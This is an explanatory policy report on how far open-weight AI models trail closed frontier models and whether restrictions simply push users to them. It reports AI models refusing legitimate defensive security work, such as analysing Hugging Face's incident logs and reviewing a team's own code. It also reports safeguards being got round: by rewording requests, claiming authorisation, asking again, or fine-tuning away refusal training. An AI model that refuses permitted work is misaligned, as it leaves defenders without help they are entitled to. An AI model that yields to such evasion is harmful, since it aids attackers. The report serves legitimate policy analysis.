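# How far open-weight AI models trail the frontier, and whether restricting frontier models only moves users to them

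## What is the displacement argument, and why does it depend on open-weight models?

The displacement argument is an objection to restrictions on the most capable AI models. A restriction is any measure that keeps some of what these models can do from some users. For example, a model may refuse to write an exploit (working code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants), a company may offer its best hacking model only to security teams it has checked, or a government may ask a company to delay a launch. The argument is that people shut out by a restriction will switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, and use it to do what the restriction prevented. If that is right, restrictions hinder honest users without stopping anyone else.

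The debate began before 2026 but became urgent that summer. In July, Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported that US limits on top models from Anthropic and OpenAI had sent users looking for open alternatives, especially Chinese ones.

### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, keeps the weights private and lets users reach the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. The most important examples here are GLM from the Beijing company Z.ai, Kimi from Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek's models. An open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*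 (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even when the developer keeps the code and training data private.

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer controls, and most safeguards depend on that. The developer can run a classifier, a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks the forbidden ones. It can also watch for patterns of misuse, ban users, fix safeguards that people get around and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware sends the developer nothing, so the developer can't scan their requests or ban them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both kinds of model, likewise says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans require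 control over access, which developers permanently give up when they publish the weights.

Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that does remain when the weights are released. But users can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on new examples. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency wrote for President Biden, notes that this takes far less skill and computing than building a model, and that users can share the altered version with others. Often fine-tuning isn't even necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use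 biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

A developer also cannot recall the weights after releasing them. Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party to shut down. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Some control remains, because many people run open models on rented machines. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones it is running, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with it, but a determined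 attacker can avoid such hosts.

People want open-weight models for the same properties that defeat safeguards. A hospital or a bank can run one without sending data to anyone else. Users pay only for the computing, can adapt the model to their own work, and don't have to worry that the provider will change or retire it. Researchers need weights for several kinds of safety research, and a wider range of companies can compete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". An industry letter of July 2026 adds that dependence on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it.

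### What developers and governments restrict

The most common restriction is a refusal, sometimes backed by a classifier. When a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set off a guardrail, the service passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, TechCrunch reported in June 2026. The security researcher Matt Suiche complained that even a request to write secure code could trigger this. Guardrails can block legitimate requests because defensive security work looks much like an attack, and in recent breaches attackers had persuaded models that they were defenders, Soni and Singh reported for Reuters.

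A second approach is vetted access, in which a developer opens a capability only to users it has approved. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited number of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. By June, hundreds of organisations in 15 countries had access. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, now has two tiers for approved defenders, which Morris describes in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Blue offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with adjusted safeguards, while Red offers specialised models that will help with exploit development.

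Governments can also delay a model's release. The Trump administration initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company gave assurances about its hacking safeguards, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. In June the administration went further with Anthropic, using export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had found a way round Fable's guardrails. It later reversed the decision on Fable 5, but Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among users abroad. The defence contractor Palantir was soon urging customers to rely on open-weight models.

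### The argument, step by step

People usually state the displacement argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A restriction leaves some users still wanting the capability it withholds.
2. An open-weight model can supply that capability.
3. Those users switch to the open-weight model.
4. So they do as much harm as they would have done with the closed model, and the restriction has prevented nothing.
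5. They also do it where no developer can see them, so the restriction has cost some oversight.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which researchers can check by testing models. If a closed model can break into systems that no open model can, a refused attacker who switches to an open model gets a worse tool, so the restriction has withheld a real capability. The premise is specifically about the restricted capability. An open model could match the frontier (the best capability that any model has reached at a given date) in everyday programming but still be worse at building exploits.

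The first premise is easy to accept for anyone with a serious motive. The third is weaker than it sounds, since running a large model takes hardware and some skill. One of the two conclusions can also be true without the other. A restriction might reduce both harm and oversight, because a user who settles for a weaker open model escapes oversight just as surely as someone who finds an equally capable model.

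The displacement argument depends on open-weight models because nobody can cut off access to a model's weights once users have downloaded them. Some users who are refused will instead look for a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past a model's safeguards. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds that work across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the developer can patch a jailbreak. Others will try a rival company's closed model, but the rival can adopt the same safeguard or come under the same law.

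### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

The security expert Bruce Schneier makes the most sweeping version of the argument in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, where he lists vetted access, export controls and blocked queries among measures that are "all futile". He gives two reasons. The Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model with a better harness (the software that directs a model's work) to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. He also judges that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 performs on a par with its US competitors. Even if US companies had some technical advantage, he writes, it would now be "only a few months' worth". That is quite a large concession, since a lead of a few months could be worth having, depending on what defenders can do with it.

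David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, made the narrower claim that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Taken literally, this includes the second premise as a condition, so it is not an argument against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models cannot handle.

Sacks was reacting to the best-documented case of displacement so far. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its security team first tried to analyze more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions with closed frontier models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Andrew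 Ng similarly reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to do a security review of his team's own code, so the team completed it with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

These cases show that refused users switch quickly, but they are weaker evidence that restrictions fail against attackers. Both teams were defenders, and an open model could do the work they needed. An attacker who was refused an exploit at the level of Mythos might not have found a substitute. The cases are better evidence that restrictions hurt the wrong people. Security researchers at Cisco Talos conflate the two claims when they write that "the adversary pays none of this penalty", which is true only if the adversary has access to an equally good model. Hugging Face was careful to write that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive,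 Clem Delangue, whose business rests on open models, has been less reserved, and says they let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

Those who reject the argument mostly accept that open models are close behind. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because a slightly weaker model with no safeguards may be more dangerous than a frontier model that has them. He concludes that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to extend restrictions to open models rather than drop them for other models. US policy has so far gone the other way. Tech Policy Press notes that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models.

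The other reply is that a restriction can be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers. AISI values the gap between closed and open models, which it put at 4 to 7 months for hacking, because it gives defenders "preparation time" with the best closed systems before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it announced Project Glasswing, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". On this view, a restriction can still be justified if the second premise is false today but becomes true by next spring.

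A third position disputes how much harm an open release would do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought the leak would have brought more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a disaster. If so, there was less harm to prevent by restricting Mythos. By late October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by his claim but admitted he was nervous about it.

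Financial interests influence much of this debate. Closed developers gain when regulators scrutinise open models, and critics including Sacks have warned of regulatory capture, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported. But OpenAI later signed the industry letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and says it has never sought a ban.

### The same reasoning in the debate over open release

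The reasoning behind the displacement argument developed in a debate over whether developers should publish weights at all, before anyone had held back a model like Mythos. Critics pointed to open models that could give information about dangerous pathogens. Defenders answered that the same information was on the internet. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned that answer into a test. They argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is how much they add to the danger of misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search.

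Their test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of the harm already happens, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then asks how much risk open models add (the marginal risk), how easily new defences could counter it, and which assumptions the answer rests on. They found six of seven published studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these easy for non-experts to produce and had already caused documented harm. The judgement on hacking applies to the models of early 2024, and they expected such judgements to change as models improved.

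The NTIA report of July 2024 adopted the test and tightened it, requiring a marginal risk to be greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies, and additional to whatever published weights already make possible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still uses the test and treats the added risk as minimal where an open model only copies what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, though it notes that most evaluations still skip the comparison.

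This test considers what an open model adds, given what closed models and other tools already provide. The displacement argument applies the same reasoning to restrictions on closed models, considering what they take away given what open models already provide. People also use this reasoning to argue against limits on open models themselves. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* says, "Restrictions do not make those models disappear", and Amodei objects to banning Chinese open models in US businesses, arguing that the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

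The two arguments can reinforce each other when used carelessly. An open developer argues that publishing a capability adds little because closed models already have it, and a closed developer then argues that restricting it achieves little because open models now have it too. Both may be right about what the other's models can do, yet together they remove every safeguard without anyone having decided that the capability is safe. NTIA warned that considering marginal risk does not make it wise to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. The open developer's argument is also flawed, because a capability that a closed developer effectively withholds is not already available. An open model that matches it therefore adds a great deal. How much it adds depends on how well the closed safeguards work, which Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to examine rather than assume.

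Both arguments therefore depend on the gap between what closed and open models can do at a given time. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government track, among other things, the lag between a capability appearing in leading proprietary models and appearing in open ones.

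## How much of a restriction's benefit survives a given gap?

Open models are usually a partial substitute for users who are refused access to a frontier model, so the displacement argument tends to be only partly right. How much good a restriction still does depends on how capable the substitute is, how many people switch to it, and how much misuse the closed developer would have caught if it had given everyone access. A short formula combines these three factors. It is a deliberate simplification, not an established result, and the numbers in the first few examples are invented.

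### A formula for the surviving share

Suppose a group of people want to do harm. Let uf be the harm they could do with the frontier model, uo the harm with the best open-weight model, and u0 the harm with older tools such as search engines and existing hacking software. When a restriction shuts them out of the frontier model, a share s of them switch to the open model and the rest fall back on older tools. Let m be the share of frontier-model harm that the developer's monitoring would have stopped without the restriction.

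Without the restriction, the group does (1 − m)uf of harm. With it, the people who switch do s·uo and the others do (1 − s)u0. The difference is what the restriction prevents. If open models did not exist, everyone would fall back on older tools and the restriction would prevent (1 − m)uf − u0. Dividing what it does prevent by what it would have prevented gives the surviving share, R:

R = [(1 − m)uf − s·uo − (1 − s)u0] / [(1 − m)uf − u0]

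If older tools are useless (u0 = 0) and the frontier model does one unit of harm (uf = 1), the formula simplifies to R = 1 − s·uo/(1 − m).

Suppose half the group switches to an open model that lets them do 40% as much harm, and monitoring would have caught nothing (s = 0.5, uo = 0.4, m = 0). The group still does 0.2 units of harm, so R = 0.8 and most of the benefit survives. If everyone switches to an open model that is just as good (s = 1, uo = 1, m = 0), then R = 0, the case people have in mind when they call restrictions futile.

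R can also be negative. Suppose everyone refused the closed model switches to an open one that is only half as harmful, but monitoring would have stopped 60% of the harm done with the closed model (s = 1, uo = 0.5, m = 0.6). These people would have done 0.4 units of harm with the closed model, but they do 0.5 with the open one. R is therefore −0.25, so the restriction increases harm even though it pushes them to a much weaker model.

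That result holds only if monitoring prevents harm rather than moving it elsewhere. A banned user can download an open model as easily as a user who was refused access. If everyone whom monitoring stopped switched to an open model, letting the group in would lead to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 units of harm, and the restriction would be the better policy. So m should count only the harm that monitoring stops from happening on any model.

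Evidence about m is thin, but some of it suggests a low value. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, insisted that the work was authorised, and carried on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, some of which had already done serious damage. One group had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. The report doesn't show how many operations Anthropic missed, so it doesn't give a value for m either.

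The share who switch probably varies a lot between attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that some already use different models at different points in their work, and adding another would take them little effort. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates sophisticated adversaries, who can also steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, from opportunistic ones, who mostly take what is easy to get. One restriction could therefore have an R near zero against an intelligence agency and a high R against a bored teenager, a difference that is lost in a single figure for all users.

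A restriction's benefit also depends on what people can already do with older tools. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. If uf is barely above u0, a restriction has almost nothing to prevent, and R means very little because it is a ratio of two tiny numbers.

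Letting u0 drift can also hide a growing risk. Last year's open models are among this year's "older tools", so each new release can look like a small addition to what people already have. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this gradual build-up of small risks into a large one a "boiling frog" scenario, and recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk first. R has a similar weakness because it is a proportion, which leaves out the size of the benefit. Keeping 20% of the benefit of a restriction that guards against a pandemic could be worth far more than keeping 90% of the benefit of one that guards against spam.

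### Fixed and moving restrictions

The formula describes a single moment, but open models keep improving. How much of the benefit survives over time depends on whether the restriction stays on one capability, like a rule that models must not write working browser exploits, or moves with the frontier, like a policy of giving each new hacking model to vetted defenders first.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner draws the same distinction between "fixed-capability targets" and "frontier targets". She argues that training the best model at any time costs more and more, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces this to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. These let more developers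 afford a given capability and the biggest spenders afford a new one, so capabilities spread even while the leaders stay ahead.

Suppose open models trail by five months, everyone who is refused switches to an open model, and monitoring catches nothing. On 1 January a closed model becomes the first model able to do some dangerous task, and its developer restricts that task. Until the end of May no open model can do it, so the restriction works fully. From June an open model can do it just as well, and R is zero. Over the first year the restriction delivers five months of protection out of twelve, or about 42% of what it would have delivered without open models, and in the second year it delivers none.

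A moving restriction covers whatever the best closed models can do at the time. By June, open models have caught up with January's frontier, but the restriction now also covers the capabilities closed models have gained since. It has some effect in all twelve months, and users who are refused are always five months behind the frontier. But it limits access to any one capability for no more than five months. By the end of December, open models can do everything the best closed models could do at the end of July.

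Whether the moving restriction does better than 42% depends on how much five months of progress helps an attacker. If a five-month-old model allows 60% as much harm as the newest one, R is 0.4 all year, which is about the same. If it allows only a quarter as much, R is 0.75.

Toner thinks the fixed capability is what matters for most misuse. Someone who wants to black out a city needs only a tool that is good enough, even if a better one exists. A moving restriction will not keep that tool from them for long, but it does keep defenders with access to closed models ahead by the length of the lag. How much that helps depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues expect that stronger models could find software flaws before attackers use weaker models to exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker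 one had helped to design.

### When a small gap matters

Some harm rises smoothly with capability. If an open model writes slightly less convincing scam emails than a closed one, slightly fewer people fall for them, and uo might be 0.9 when uf is 1. If everyone switches to the open model and monitoring catches nothing, a restriction keeps only a tenth of its benefit. Smooth harms can also level off. Once emails are good enough to fool most of the people who can be fooled, further progress at the frontier adds little harm, so the gap matters little.

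Other harm occurs only if a task succeeds completely. An exploit, for example, has to run before it does any damage. A small difference in skill can then decide the outcome, because errors compound over a long task. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. One of AISI's simulated corporate networks takes 32 steps to take over. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete all 32 about 73% of the time, while one that succeeds at 95% would do so about 19% of the time.

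*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that the length of task a model has an even chance of finishing grows faster and faster as its accuracy per step approaches 100%. That length rises from about 14 steps at 95% accuracy to about 69 at 99%, so progress that looks slow on a test of short questions can be rapid on long tasks.

This probably overstates the effect for real agents. Toby Ord, who had proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate through a task, concluded in 2026 that the rate probably falls as the task goes on. If so, agents complete long tasks more often than the formula implies. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) questions that conclusion, because mixing easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task never changed. Attackers can also try again, and a model with a 19% chance per attempt would succeed at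 least once in ten independent attempts about 88% of the time. Thresholds therefore protect best where each failure sets the attacker back or triggers an alarm.

The gap between two closed models was much larger when measured by working exploits than by benchmark score. On CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had both models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment.

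If Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview and everyone it refuses switches to an open model exactly as good as Opus 4.6, with u0 and m at zero, the benefit that survives depends on how harm is measured. If harm is proportional to the benchmark score, uo is 80% of uf and a fifth of the benefit survives. If harm is proportional to the number of working exploits, uo is about 1% of uf and about 99% survives. Most of the disagreement about whether open models have "caught up" could be about which measure better reflects harm.

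The threshold also means that restrictions do little once open models have passed it. Uren argues that "straightforward, workaday hacking" no longer needs a frontier model, and that the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. If that is right, refusing this kind of help prevents almost nothing, however far ahead the best closed models are. For threshold harm, a restriction's benefit depends on how long open models take to cross the threshold after closed models do, and the score gap on a given day is a poor guide to that.

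### What defenders have to do with the time

A restriction on a fixed capability gives defenders a head start before open models catch up. Some of the benefit needs no further effort, because a ransomware gang that can't work for five months has fewer victims overall. But an attacker planning one large attack may wait for the open models. The benefit lasts only if defenders use the head start to make changes that remain in place afterwards. For example, once everyone has patched a flaw, attackers can't exploit it with any model. In the formula's terms, such changes lower uf, uo and u0 together.

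The idea comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually keep it quiet until the vendor can release a fix. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cited that custom to argue against publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities until it was demonstrably safe to do so. The comparison is useful, but fixing one flaw is much quicker than fixing the thousands that a model like Mythos Preview can find. When Carlini and colleagues announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports by hand to avoid flooding the maintainers.

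Anthropic's disclosure rules give a maintainer up to 135 days before the company publishes the details of a flaw. Users then have to install the fix. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches. They had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. If a flaw took the full 135 days to fix and users took another 43 to patch it, it would stay open for almost six months, which is longer than a five-month lag. Some fixes come much sooner. For example, maintainers had already repaired a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system by the time of the announcement. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into exploits, so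 the slowest organisations could be worse off in the middle of the head start than at the beginning.

Commey puts this race into a formula. If defenders finish deploying their protection at an average rate μ per year, and adversaries obtain a substitute at an average rate λ, the chance that defenders get there first within a window of τ years is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

A restriction can last a year and give defenders almost no benefit. In one of the paper's examples, defenders take two years on average, adversaries take three months, and the restriction lasts one year. The chance that the protection is ready in time is 11%, and an unlimited restriction would raise it only to 11.1%. If both sides take five months on average and the restriction stays in place, the chance is 50%. Speeding up defenders improves the odds just as slowing down adversaries does, so a developer that holds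 back a model without helping anyone to patch is using only one of the two ways to improve them.

Preparation for biological attacks takes longer. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed slowing the spread of the knowledge and materials needed to start a pandemic while governments build defences. These would include sequencing that can detect any spreading pathogen, respirators for essential workers, and lights that kill airborne viruses. Esvelt also wanted all DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders, which he estimated could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

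On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require such screening in the United States, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write the rules. A five-month head start beginning that day would have ended in late June, probably well before any company had to change its practices. Once in force, screening would work against users of every model, open or closed. A few months of delay help projects like this only if the work is already under way. Toner therefore wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as slower releases, since early warning gives people more time to prepare without restricting anyone's access.

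### Does a finite lag make restriction futile?

Uren expects that everyone will eventually be able to run a model at the level of Mythos on a desktop computer, and he calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their systems. But restrictions can give governments more time to do that. If the work takes years, as he seems to accept when he calls it a "heavy lift", then delaying attackers' access to the tools by five months is a real advantage, even if it is nowhere near enough time to finish.

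Uren takes a different view of temporary measures in the same newsletter. He says police shut down Bumblebee, a program that criminals used to install other malware, in May 2024, and it was back by October. He still thinks such operations are worthwhile, because criminals lose time and money rebuilding and trust each other less, and he compares the work to mowing a lawn. Much the same logic applies to a restriction that moves with the frontier, except that restricting a general-purpose model also blocks some of its legitimate users, while a police raid does very little harm to honest people.

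The stronger objection is therefore about the effort required. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points to nuclear weapons, where stopping their spread has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. That was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and published weights have no such bottleneck. This is a good argument against trying to stop the spread of AI capabilities forever, and Toner agrees with it. It is a much weaker argument against a developer keeping its own model back for a few months. Toner considers that sort of friction valuable, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to limits on capability.

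A restriction can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after about 13 months on average, and ordinary defenders after about 17. After a year, 61% of the adversaries but only 50% of the defenders would have one. If a state already has an equivalent model, restricting another takes nothing away from it and may leave its targets with worse defences. The restriction could still be justified because it stops opportunistic attackers, who may have no substitute. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each was best in some of them. Open release with safeguards was best most often, in 44% of cases, and early access for defenders was best in 31%. Commey warns that these shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they are not evidence that one policy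 is usually right.

Toner doesn't claim that delay will be enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or the necessary defences could be very hard to build. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no head start.

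## How is a lag measured in months?

To measure a lag, researchers score an open-weight model, find the first closed model with an equal or higher score, and subtract one release date from the other. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

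On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the lines for closed and open models, and the score gap is the vertical distance on a given day. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which made the score gap 31 points. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast closed models have been improving, since 31 points might be six weeks of progress or a year's.

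The two measures can also change independently. If a company releases a far better closed model, the score gap widens immediately but the lag stays the same, because the date Fable 5.1 reached 337 hasn't changed. The blogger scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Claude Mythos Preview did not change the lag of Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, because K3 was far below its level.

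The usual lag measures how long open models took to reach a level they already have, but a developer deciding whether to hold back a new model wants to know how long they will take to match it. That requires a forecast, and such forecasts are fragile. In July, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models and estimated that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. But by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 had put Fable 5 only a point below Mythos Preview. The two results come from different indexes, so they don't strictly conflict, but the 11-month forecast now looks too long.

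### Comparing models that took different tests

The method needs one score per model, but models often take different tests. Tests also saturate, meaning that the best models all score close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common.

Item response theory (IRT) gets around this. Exam boards use it to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

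p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is higher, its chance is above 50%. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results at once.

Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared through a third that has taken both tests. Suppose model A solves 80% of test X, model C solves 50% of a harder test, Y, and model B solves 50% of X and 20% of Y. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On X, A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so A has four times B's odds. On Y, C's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 4, so C also has four times B's odds. If the tasks within each test are equally hard, A and C are equally able.

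The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies the formula to individual tasks. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI also used IRT to fill in missing results. It ran V4 Pro on only some of 285 hacking challenges and estimated that the model would score 32% on the whole set.

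CAISI reports ability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so a lead of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 had 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task.

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds of success by 14, but its chance of success usually rises by a much smaller factor. On a task that V4 Pro completes 90% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 99% chance. If V4 Pro completes the task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 93%, and if V4 Pro completes it 1% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is about 12%. The lead therefore matters most, in relative terms, on tasks that the weaker model almost never completes, and those are often the tasks that restrictions are about.

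To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for an earlier US model at about V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, released about eight months before. But CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open ones. The two comparisons mostly coincide because the strongest open models have been Chinese, but they would differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American one published its weights.

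Epoch AI's equivalent is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. It works with a model's score on a whole benchmark rather than on single tasks, and adds a slope α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope accounts for the fact that some benchmarks separate similar models more sharply than others. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, at about 145. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The change in odds per ECI point therefore depends on the benchmark, whereas on CAISI's scale the change per point is fixed.

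The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. The fit uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume the steady lag that the data show between open and closed models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the approach, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings. The remaining comparisons rely on chains like the one that linked A to C.

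A model's score can also change after publication, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds new results. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of about 144 in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis and about 147 in its 2026 update. Two lags measured with different versions of the index may differ for this reason alone.

### Which dates to subtract

Even with perfect scores, the measured lag depends on which dates are used. An open model can be dated from its announcement or from the release of its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, and Axios reported a two-week wait for GLM-5.3's weights. The weights date is the right one for the displacement argument, because the model is in effect closed until then. The announcement date is better for judging how far behind the developer's engineers are.

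For closed models, most researchers use the public release date, although a company may have had the model for some time before then. For example, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its April launch.

A bigger difference comes from when the measurement is made. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out. On 3 December, Raschka put it 93 days behind. Its score still matched Fable 5.1's, but 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured to the current date grows by a day every day until an open developer releases something better, and then it drops. If open developers release a new leader every three months, each two months behind the frontier, headlines written on release day will give a lag of two months, but the lag will grow to five months before the next release and average three and a half.

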